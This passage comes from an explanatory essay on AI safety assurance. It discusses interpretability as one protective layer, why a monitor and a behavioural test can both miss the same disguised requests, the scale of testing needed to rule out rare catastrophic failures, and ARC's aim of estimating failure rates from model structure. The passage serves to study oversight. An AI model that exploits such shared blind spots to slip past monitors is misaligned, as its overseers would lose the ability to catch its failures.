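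Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one layer of protection among several. They think partial understanding combined with strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for ordinary AI services, though perhaps not where the stakes are high. Their conclusion is reasonable if the layers fail in different circumstances. A monitor and a behavioural test that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if the same disguised requests defeated both.

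Testing alone becomes impractical for rare and catastrophic failures. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one request in a million, a company would need about 3 million representative trials without a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope to detect structure as training adds it to a model and use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. Such an estimate might be possible even if no test had ever produced a failure.

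Winer presents this as a goal and lists what it would still require. The method might work for a network without convenient parts, because it would not have to produce an explanation short enough for a person to follow. But it would need an accurate description of the requests the model will receive. It would also have to account for routes through the network that are inactive on ordinary requests, because a rare failure might depend on one of them.
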